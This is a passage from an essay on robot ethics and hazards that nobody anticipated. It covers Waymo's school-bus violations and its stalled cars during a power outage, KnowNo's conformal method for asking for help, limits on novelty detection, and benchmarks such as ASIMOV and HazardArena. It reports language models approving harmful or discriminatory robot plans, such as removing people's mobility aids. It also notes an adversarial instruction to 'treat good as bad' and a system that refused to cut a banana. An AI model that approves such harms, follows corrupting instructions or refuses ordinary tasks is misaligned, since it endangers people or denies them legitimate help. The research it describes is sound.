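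Waymo's cars did react to the school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that a software problem could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph on 22 September 2025 and passed a bus before it had retracted its stop arm. When NHTSA asked Waymo for information, it described an earlier incident in Atlanta in which a car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a bus and turned around the front of it.

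Austin ISD, the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. In one of those five, the car drove past the bus while a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo finished another update on 17 November and filed a recall in December, but violations continued in January.

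NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?". The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had the right category, but a person gave it the wrong information about the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the same bus.

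These failures differ from the one in Tempe because Waymo had planned for the condition. Even when a hazard is on the list, the car must still recognise it in every variation of light and angle, and keep responding correctly until it has passed.

A narrower domain would have helped here. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The restriction would have cost Waymo some fares and left some passengers looking for another ride, but refusing it left the risk with children, who had no say in the decision.

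It is still unclear whether the recall worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post citing the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March.

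### A better average with an incomplete model

A car can have gaps like these and still injure fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one. Over 10 million miles, the fleet would have 10 such crashes and human drivers would have 30. Four of the fleet's 10 crashes could still result from a single gap in its environment model that no human driver has.

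Researchers employed by Waymo have published comparisons of this kind, and their results favour the company's cars. They divide crashes with a reported injury by the miles the cars drove without anyone at the wheel, then compare that rate with a benchmark for human drivers, based on crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. People leave many minor crashes unreported, while companies must report nearly all of theirs, so the benchmark must be adjusted upward. The result depends partly on the size of that adjustment and on how well the benchmark matches the streets and hours the cars drove. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a claim about deaths requires data from far more miles.

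The researchers' employer has an interest in the result. That is a reason for outsiders to check the data and the adjustments, but it doesn't make the result wrong.

Even a sound average doesn't show who gets hurt. Goodall cites an argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that fewer deaths overall might be unacceptable if more cyclists died. A fleet that rarely hit other cars but failed to predict the movements of people pushing bicycles could reduce total deaths while killing more of those people. Counting pedestrians and cyclists separately from car occupants can reveal such a shift if there are enough crashes in each group.

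Averages can also mislead when the two groups being compared have different exposure. Waymo's chief safety officer defended its record around Austin's school buses by saying that human drivers there had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year. That is a lower rate than people's only if Waymo's cars make up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that meet stopped buses there. Waymo says that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week, but that figure covers the whole country, so it doesn't show whether they do better than people in Austin.

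In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If both speeds are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at the human driver's speed.

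The calculation starts when the child appeared and takes the car's speed of 17 mph as given. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a driver who had noticed the children and the parked SUV might have slowed down before the girl ran out. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at the start and end of the day.

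## Can a robot tell when its model no longer fits?

The cars in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin kept driving when their software's model of the street was wrong. A robot might avoid such accidents if it could notice that its model no longer fit and then do something safe, such as stopping or asking a person. It would not need a complete model, and nobody would have to list every disturbing factor in advance.

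This proposal needs both parts to work. Uber's software did register Elaine Herzberg as an unknown object, but the car drove on.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

Novelty detection compares what a robot senses now with the data it learned from. One common method uses the robot's classifier, the program that sorts pictures into categories. In a floor robot trained on carpet, tile and wood, the classifier might give a floorboard a 97% probability of being wood, but split spilled cereal 45%, 35% and 20% among the three categories. If its engineers set the robot to treat anything with a top probability below 70% as unfamiliar, it will treat the cereal that way.

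The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, whatever is in the picture. A frozen puddle might look so much like tile that the classifier gives tile a probability of 95%, and the robot would drive onto the ice.

Runtime monitoring uses a separate program to check that certain conditions still hold while the robot works. A monitor on the robot with the slipping wheel could compare the turn implied by its wheel counters with the turn its gyroscope measures, and stop the robot if they differ by more than 2 degrees. This would catch the 9.5-degree slip whether water, marbles or a loose rug had caused it. One check on an effect can cover many causes, which is an advantage over a list of causes.

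A monitor misses any problem that doesn't produce the effect it checks for. For example, the insecticide around the ladybird would not set off a monitor that checks LADYBIRD's movements. Monitors also tend to react late. If a wheel has slipped on a flat floor, the robot can still recover, but it can't if the wheel has slipped off the top stair.

A robot that detects its own uncertainty may not know which of its options is the right action, or the right action may not be among them. Asking a person can resolve the first kind of uncertainty fairly easily, and the best-known method for deciding when to ask was designed mainly for that kind.

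### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next). In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

The language model receives a written description of the scene and proposes four actions, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives its confidence in each option. These confidences can be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for their errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

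Suppose the engineers collect 19 practice scenarios, mark the correct option in each, and want the set to include the correct option 90% of the time. For each scenario they compute a score:

score = 1 − (confidence in the correct option)

A high score means the language model had little confidence in the right answer. The engineers sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the robot will keep every option in which the language model has at least 0.3 confidence.

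If the robot's confidence is 0.55 in the plastic bowl and 0.35 in the metal one, it keeps both options and asks which to use. If its confidence in the plastic bowl is 0.85, it keeps only that option and goes ahead.

The 90% comes from ranking the new scenario's score among those of the 19 practice scenarios. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set includes the correct option.

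This argument holds even if the language model is poor. A poor model gives correct answers low confidence, which loosens the threshold, so more options stay in the set and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options labelled D and E, whatever those options were. In their kitchen task, the robot still met the target with GPT-3.5, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

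The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 scenarios that the engineers might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too strict, and there is about an 8% chance that the true rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability. For tasks with several steps, labelling the 400 scenarios took about four hours.

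In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but the language model had information about only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method that added up confidences asked at 72%. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials. A language model more accurate than those of 2023 would need to ask less often to reach the same target.

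In the office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out.

It also assumes that people answer correctly. If a robot with a 90% target asks in 60% of cases and gets a wrong answer to 1 question in 20, its success rate could fall to 87%. People do make such mistakes, as the Waymo assistant in Austin did when asked about the school bus.

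A more serious limit, which Ren and colleagues call the primary one, is that the written description must include everything relevant in the scene. Suppose the plastic bowl contains a metal fork that the robot's camera missed. The language model might assign a confidence of 0.9 to the plastic bowl, so the robot would start the microwave without asking. The option "not listed here" would be correct, but nothing in the description would raise the model's confidence in it.

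### "None of the above"

Later work has tried to make that last option more useful. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that KnowNo assumes the robot has the physical skill it needs. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each with a learned model. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, then describes the results in words. The same kind of model judges which result fits the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above".

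Conformal prediction again produces a set. If the set holds one movement, the arm carries it out. If it holds several options, the arm asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the arm asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the corrections.

The method has to counter the vision-language model's bias towards whatever the arm can do. If a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean, including that the user is left-handed, and estimate how likely each meaning is. This shifts some probability to "none of the above".

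In tests on a real arm, asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15% compared with an earlier system that did not adjust its confidence. The arm also needed less help than one that called for a person whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. When the task was to place a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of time steps instead of 16%, counting each question as one step. Disagreement is a poor reason to call for help when there are several good ways to pick up a cup.

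The mathematical guarantee assumes that the descriptions of the predicted results are faithful. If the learned model doesn't predict that a full cup will spill, the description won't include a spill, and "none of the above" will look like the wrong answer. Unless the model predicts the arm's failure, this option won't reveal that the arm can't do what the user wants.

Other researchers have applied related ideas to robots that turn pictures and instructions directly into movement. *INSIGHT* (2025) examines when such a robot should ask for help, and *SentryVLA* (2026) combines uncertainty estimates with monitoring of the robot's state. *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction sets to choose how a robot moves while searching for an object in unfamiliar buildings.

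### When the new home is unlike the old ones

The argument about ranks fails if the new scenario comes from a different source. Suppose a company calibrates a robot in offices and then sells it to families. In 80% of requests, the home resembles an office and the robot's set contains the right action 90% of the time. The other 20% involve children, pets or medicine, and the set contains the right action only 40% of the time. Overall, the set contains the right action 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time, and most of the errors involve children, pets or medicine, where they are likely to do the most harm.

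Conformal prediction assumes that the practice scenarios resemble the ones the robot will meet, so its guarantee depends on how well those scenarios are chosen. PAC guarantees make a similar assumption. Yuan and colleagues drew their 40 test cases from the same distribution as the 80 they used for calibration. That is the right way to check the method, but it can't show how the arm would behave in a different laboratory.

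An owner could check the promise by counting the sets that lack the right action. A 90% target allows for about five in 50 requests, so 15 would be strong evidence that the home differs from the practice scenarios. The engineers could then recalibrate with cases from that home. Counting works for common differences, such as a household's unusual names for things, but a difference that appears once a year would hardly change the count.

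### Can a robot learn to detect anything unfamiliar?

A general detector of unfamiliar inputs would solve this problem, because the robot could stop relying on its guarantee whenever the detector raised an alarm. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when such a detector is possible, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, a program trains only on familiar examples. It must then classify new familiar inputs correctly and flag all others, without knowing what the others will be or how common they are.

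They proved that no program can learn to do this for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, unless the task is trivial. The problem arises when the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose wet and dry polished wood look identical to the floor robot's camera. The familiar floors are all dry, and 30% of them are polished wood. Every unfamiliar floor is wet polished wood. Let α be the share of all floors that are unfamiliar.

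A robot that accepts all polished wood is wrong on a share α of floors, and one that flags all of it is wrong on 0.3 × (1 − α). If α is 1%, accepting is much better, with errors on 1% of floors against 29.7%. If α is 50%, flagging is better, with errors on 15% against 50%. But the training pictures show only dry floors and are the same in both cases, so the program can't learn which rule to choose from them, however many it has.

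Fang and colleagues proved that, under conditions many practical systems meet, detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable even if none of them looks exactly like a familiar one. For standard neural networks in this setting, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets this requirement, but even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10^241 possible versions.

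Inputs that are very unlike the familiar ones are easier to detect. If a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and one working method measures how far a new input lies from its nearest familiar neighbours. A detector trained on photographs of everyday objects can learn to reject handwritten digits. Rejecting photographs of similar objects from other categories is harder, and may be impossible to guarantee. For a home robot, a flooded room might be easier to flag than a thin film of water.

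Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to a measure that doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This measure is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. They proved similar impossibility theorems for it and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

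These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work in every case, but a particular detector may still work well in a particular house. The theorems also don't cover a robot that can press a foot or a moisture sensor against the floor to tell wet wood from dry when the two look the same in images, or one whose engineers have trained it on examples of hazards they already know. Both methods help with wet floors only if someone has anticipated that a floor might be wet.

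Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to moral importance. A robot that checks for unfamiliar things would flag a harmless new purple sofa, but it could miss the ladybird in the powder because it looks like any other ladybird.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose engineers build an excellent detector that catches 99% of novel situations and gives a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary ones. If 1 situation in 1,000 is novel, 100,000 situations include 100 novel ones, of which the detector catches 99. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

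The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often situations are novel. If 1 situation in 100 is novel, half the alarms would be correct, and if 1 in 10,000 is, about 1% would be. As Fang and colleagues stress, nobody knows the rate of novel situations in advance, so a maker can't calculate the share of correct alarms for a new home before the robot has worked there.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still informative because it raises the chance of novelty from 0.1% to 9%. If carrying on in a novel situation is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the expected loss from carrying on after an alarm is about nine pauses, so the robot should stop. Stopping is the better choice as long as carrying on is more than roughly 11 times as bad as a needless pause. But a robot that meets 1,000 situations a day would stop about 11 times, only one of those stops would be justified,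 and its owner might well switch the detector off. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking for much the same reason.

A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same accuracy made its errors independently, about 91% of the situations that set off both would be novel. Two cameras facing the same low sun would not make independent errors. A person looking at the scene may, which is one reason to have robots ask people, but this only works when someone is free to answer.

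### The San Francisco power cut

In the calculation above, every stop does the same small amount of harm. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city where the traffic lights were out.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

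City officials quoted company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some accounts give a similar figure as a number of cars. That is probably a mistake, because *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800, which means many cars must have stopped more than once.

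The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m.

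Emergency workers couldn't easily reach anyone who could move the cars. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department said her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

According to Waymo, its cars recognised the dark traffic lights, had a suitable rule for them and requested help when uncertain. The cars didn't have the information that lights were out across much of the city, and Waymo said it would start sending them information about regional outages. Each request was sensible on its own, but the system for answering requests also depended on normal conditions, including few cars sending them at the same time.

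Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour it holds 600 requests and a new one waits 15 minutes. The waiting cars also block each other. Smith observes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Communications can fail as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage it covers disrupted mobile phone networks.

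Stopping therefore has ethical consequences. A car that waits in a junction protects its passenger and the people crossing in front of it, but it delays whoever needs the road, including a patient in an ambulance. For one car at one dark traffic signal, the wait may well be justified, because a wrong guess could kill someone and a pause usually delays others by only a minute. If a whole fleet follows the same rule, it can block a fire engine. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman trapped under it.

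A fallback needs some model of its own, covering at least where the robot is, who is behind it and how long it may have to wait. A company could give its cars a ranked list: cross slowly if the junction is clear, otherwise move to the kerb, and wait in the lane only if neither is possible. It could also limit how long a car waits for an answer. None of these rules works in every situation, but a company can test them in simulation with the whole fleet requesting answers at once, as might happen in a citywide power cut, which is foreseeable in a city with earthquakes.

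In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that require backup remote staff in the same article. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that a member of Congress proposed federal standards in July 2026, after more traffic disruption on Independence Day. The standards are meant to keep driverless taxis out of the way of emergency crews.

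A self-driving car that recognises too late that it cannot handle a situation on a freeway may have no safe fallback, because stopping in a fast lane can be as dangerous as driving on. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. In this case the regulator judged that the cars could not handle the conditions, and its order applied before they reached another construction zone.

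## Do robots with broad learned knowledge avoid the problem?

LADYBIRD's decision tree has no question about poison because Bendel did not write one. Some newer robots run on large models trained on text, images and recorded robot movements, so they may recognise hazards that no engineer listed. A model trained on millions of web pages has probably processed many warnings about insecticide. If the robot's camera showed powder along the skirting board, the model might recognise it as a danger to the ladybird.

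Robots' broad learned knowledge suggests that older objections to robot ethics, such as the lack of common sense that Moor discussed, are out of date. In 2009, roboticists also said they had not programmed Asimov's laws into their machines because the laws were in English and they had no way to turn them into code. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report this explanation in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that engineers can now give a robot its rules in ordinary language.

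Large models also ease part of the relevance problem. Dennett's R2D1 sat still because it had to examine each implication before ignoring it. A neural network doesn't derive implications one at a time. Training has already made some features of a scene affect its output more than others, so the network can respond to a hot cup beside a child without first proving that the walls will keep their colour. This helps a robot find a relevant fact in time, mainly in situations like those in its training data. The robot may still miss the right fact, or its camera may be unable to detect it.

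### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movement commands. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an early system, RT-2, as a turning point. RT-2 treats movements as tokens, the small units in which a language model processes text.

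Suppose a gripper can move up to 12.8 cm left or right in one step. Engineers can divide that 25.6 cm range into 256 intervals of 1 mm and give each a token. The network then chooses a distance the way it would choose the next word of a sentence. Other VLAs, such as π0, generate the numbers directly.

A VLA can be written as a probability distribution:

π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ, x)

Here x is the instruction, o₀ to oₜ are the camera images up to time t, and aₜ is the next movement. For a robot arm, aₜ is often seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open. After the arm moves, its cameras take new pictures and the network runs again. During training, engineers adjust the network until its movements resemble those in the recordings.

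A learned world model predicts what will happen around the robot after an action. In training, it receives pictures and an action from a recording, predicts the next pictures, and is corrected where its predictions differ from the recording. A robot can use the model to compare the predicted results of several actions, as Yuan and colleagues' robot arm did.

Nobody has to program each effect into a model that learns from video. After training on many videos of people moving furniture, it might predict that moving the bedside table also moves the box of pills on it, an effect the care robot's programmer forgot to list. But some other part of the system must still recognise the harm in the predicted picture, which is that the pills are now by the window and the patient can no longer reach them.

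*VoLo* describes systems that predict future video and actions together but still carry out each batch of actions largely without checking the results along the way. If the pills slid off the table halfway through a batch, the robot might not respond until the batch ended.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that splits robot control between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns each step into movement. The reasoning model could therefore still catch a hazard that the VLA misses.

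### The ASIMOV benchmark and its robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind created the ASIMOV benchmark to measure whether large models agree with people about which instructions a robot should not follow. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene. The benchmark also includes questions based on reports of injuries treated in US hospitals.

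People judged whether many of these instructions were undesirable. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match their judgments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% without any special rules, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers also tested robot constitutions, sets of plain-language rules that engineers place before each request to the model. They had a model write rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, to prevent the accidents it had imagined. The model then merged the rules, leaving out those that overlapped or conflicted.

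To improve a rule, a language model generates a case in which the rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment for it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, so a robot might not perform life-saving surgery. An amendment could require it to minimise harm instead. This resembles McCarthy's solver, who could always think of another way for the boat trip to go wrong, and nothing guarantees that the exceptions will run out.

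More amendments did not always help. After ten rounds, agreement rose from 79.1% to 85.7% for a generated set of 32 rules but fell from 85.1% to 81.5% for Asimov's three laws.

The best constitution's reported score of 84.3% is the average of 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. Without a constitution, telling the model to treat good as bad cut its score to 33.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the constitution, because the researchers asked the model without one whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule.

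In normal use, the best constitution, which had 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, added only about four percentage points. A constitution that read "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Most of the useful knowledge evidently came from the model itself. The written rules were more valuable as protection against a model that someone had corrupted.

Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

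The hospital reports strengthen the benchmark because they describe real accidents, including any that nobody foresaw. But they cover physical injuries, so they would rarely reveal a robot's failure to recognise humiliation or a breach of privacy. The remaining questions depend largely on what a language model could generate, so a hazard missing from its knowledge could also be missing from the test.

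### Later ASIMOV tests and Gemini Robotics

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures, each paired with a rule about a robot's physical limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

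GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly chose the most likely type of injury from four options in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse on questions that involved an action. The best models scored 74% on how a proposed action would affect the risk and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be after that action.

Accuracy was lower on videos than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5, and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also estimated the last moment at which someone could prevent an injury, with an average error of 0.75 seconds. That error may be small enough when a child is climbing onto a chair, but it is longer than the 0.4 seconds or so that a cup takes to fall to the floor from an 80 cm table.

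For the pictures, a model had to point only to objects the robot could handle safely, given a rule such as a 20 kg lifting limit. Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more examples, and it broke the rules less often than any other model. Newer models have replaced those of September 2025, so the exact scores are out of date, but the study still shows that a model can be good at naming a danger and much worse at working out what a particular robot should do about it.

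In the newest Gemini results, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. They also report that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. These are Google DeepMind's tests of its own product, and Hansen and Xu do not give the number of trials with the humanoid or how often it failed to stop. The humanoid test also involves a hazard that robot engineers have listed for decades, a person standing too close.

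Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how the reasoning model supervises a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to the decisions a care robot would face than naming an injury is, but refusing a command is only one part of acting safely.

In its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Yet its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, calls the system ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments.

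### Prejudice and harmful requests

A model trained on human writing can learn prejudices along with useful facts. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several highly rated language models on decisions a robot might leave to them, such as how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show and how to help at home or in a rescue. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied".

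The researchers also gave the models freely worded requests. The models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful ones, including requests to take away people's mobility aids. Every model failed the tests. No robot carried out these requests, so the study measured only whether the models would approve a harmful plan.

Having the relevant knowledge is not enough, as the mobility aid example shows. A large language model has almost certainly learned from its training text that people rely on canes for balance, but the models in this study still approved the request.

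Prejudice is a different fault from an unmodelled factor. The model contains a false association, so listing everything the model doesn't know would not reveal it. An engineer would have to compare the model's decisions about people who differ only in the relevant description, as Azeem and colleagues did.

Later models may refuse more of these requests. Azeem and colleagues suggest checking a general-purpose model for particular operational design domains if nobody can show that it is safe for every request. The maker would then need to restrict where and how the robot works, despite the model's broad knowledge.

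### When the same movement becomes dangerous

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested whether a robot arm would carry out dangerous instructions. It paired each dangerous task, such as handing a baby a knife, with a safe one that needed almost the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy. If the arm can do the safe task, clumsiness is less likely to explain why it doesn't do the dangerous one.

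The researchers trained π0 on demonstrations of the safe tasks only and ran it on a real arm, with 100 trials in each condition. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and harmless substitutes for the hazards, and a person stood by with an emergency stop. They then repeated the trials with a version of π0 also trained on examples of refusing.

| Task family | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task completed after refusal training |
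|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Before refusal training, the arm completed the dangerous tasks almost as often as the safe ones. Many of its failures on the dangerous tasks were probably not refusals. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the critical position just before the harm in 61%. A test that counted only completed accidents would have scored some runs in which the robot dropped the object as good judgement.

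Chen and colleagues also trained three other VLAs on the safe tasks in simulation. As the VLAs improved at these tasks, they became more likely to complete the dangerous ones. This is understandable, since the training taught them to copy movements and included no examples of refusing.

To teach refusal, the researchers added demonstrations in which the robot starts moving towards the objects and then returns to a safe position. Dangerous completions fell from 198 in 500 trials to 2, while the average for safe tasks barely changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that looked or sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. This is strong evidence that a VLA can learn to refuse. But the researchers generated the refusal examples from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so somebody had already listed these hazards, and the study does not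 show that the arm would refuse a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

The researchers also tried adding a separate vision-language model that could stop the arm. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the cases involving lost or damaged belongings. It also raised false alarms on a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to move may suppress or bypass safety knowledge it already has. Their evidence is indirect because the model that recognised the hazards was separate from the VLAs that caused them, so the VLAs may never have had the same knowledge.

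The trials may also overstate the danger from a complete system, because π0 ran without a reasoning model to reject the instruction first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining a VLA with such a model and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

However, every dangerous instruction in the trials asked directly for the harmful result. An instruction to move a table with a patient's pills on it is harder to judge, because the request is innocent and the harm is a side effect. A robot that has learned to refuse to hand over knives could still move the table and take the pills away from the patient.

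### Why recognising a hazard is not acting safely

| Test | What the system had to do | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Judge instructions in text and pictures | Recognising a hazard |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Identify injuries, judge actions, point to suitable objects | Recognising a hazard, with some judgement of actions |
| Azeem and colleagues | Make decisions about people, accept or reject requests | Choosing a safe plan |
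| ASIMOV-Agentic | Refuse unsafe commands, judge whether a task is possible, ask for help | Choosing a safe plan |
| Gemini humanoid trial | Stop when a person is nearby | Acting safely with a body |
| Chen and colleagues, real arm | Carry out safe and dangerous instructions | Acting safely with a body |

Someone who describes a scene in writing has already solved much of the relevance problem by choosing which details to include. Whoever described the child with the pill picked out the pill, the child's age and the grandmother's pill case from everything else in the room. A robot's camera would also show the curtains, the toys and the television, and the pill might be visible for less than a second. Briggs made a similar complaint about earlier work in machine ethics.

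A robot that recognises a hazard must also choose a suitable response and carry it out in time. Suppose a robot notices 70% of hazards through its camera, makes a safe plan for 90% of those, and carries out 80% of those plans. It then deals safely with 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%, of the hazards it meets. The same robot could still identify 92% of hazards in written descriptions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* adds that a safety check takes time, so even a correct decision can come too late.

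Simulation tests more of this process than written questions do, but it leaves out some of the consequences. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, notes that resetting a simulation does not show that a robot can recover in the physical world. If a simulated robot spills bleach, researchers can reset the simulation, but a real robot would have to keep people away from the spill and avoid spreading it with its wheels.

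### Fewer gaps, or gaps that are harder to find?

These results may mean that broad knowledge leaves fewer factors unmodelled. A robot using a large model can have categories for spiders, poison, canes and electrical sockets without anyone writing them into a decision tree. The high scores on written hazards support this, at least for what the models can recognise.

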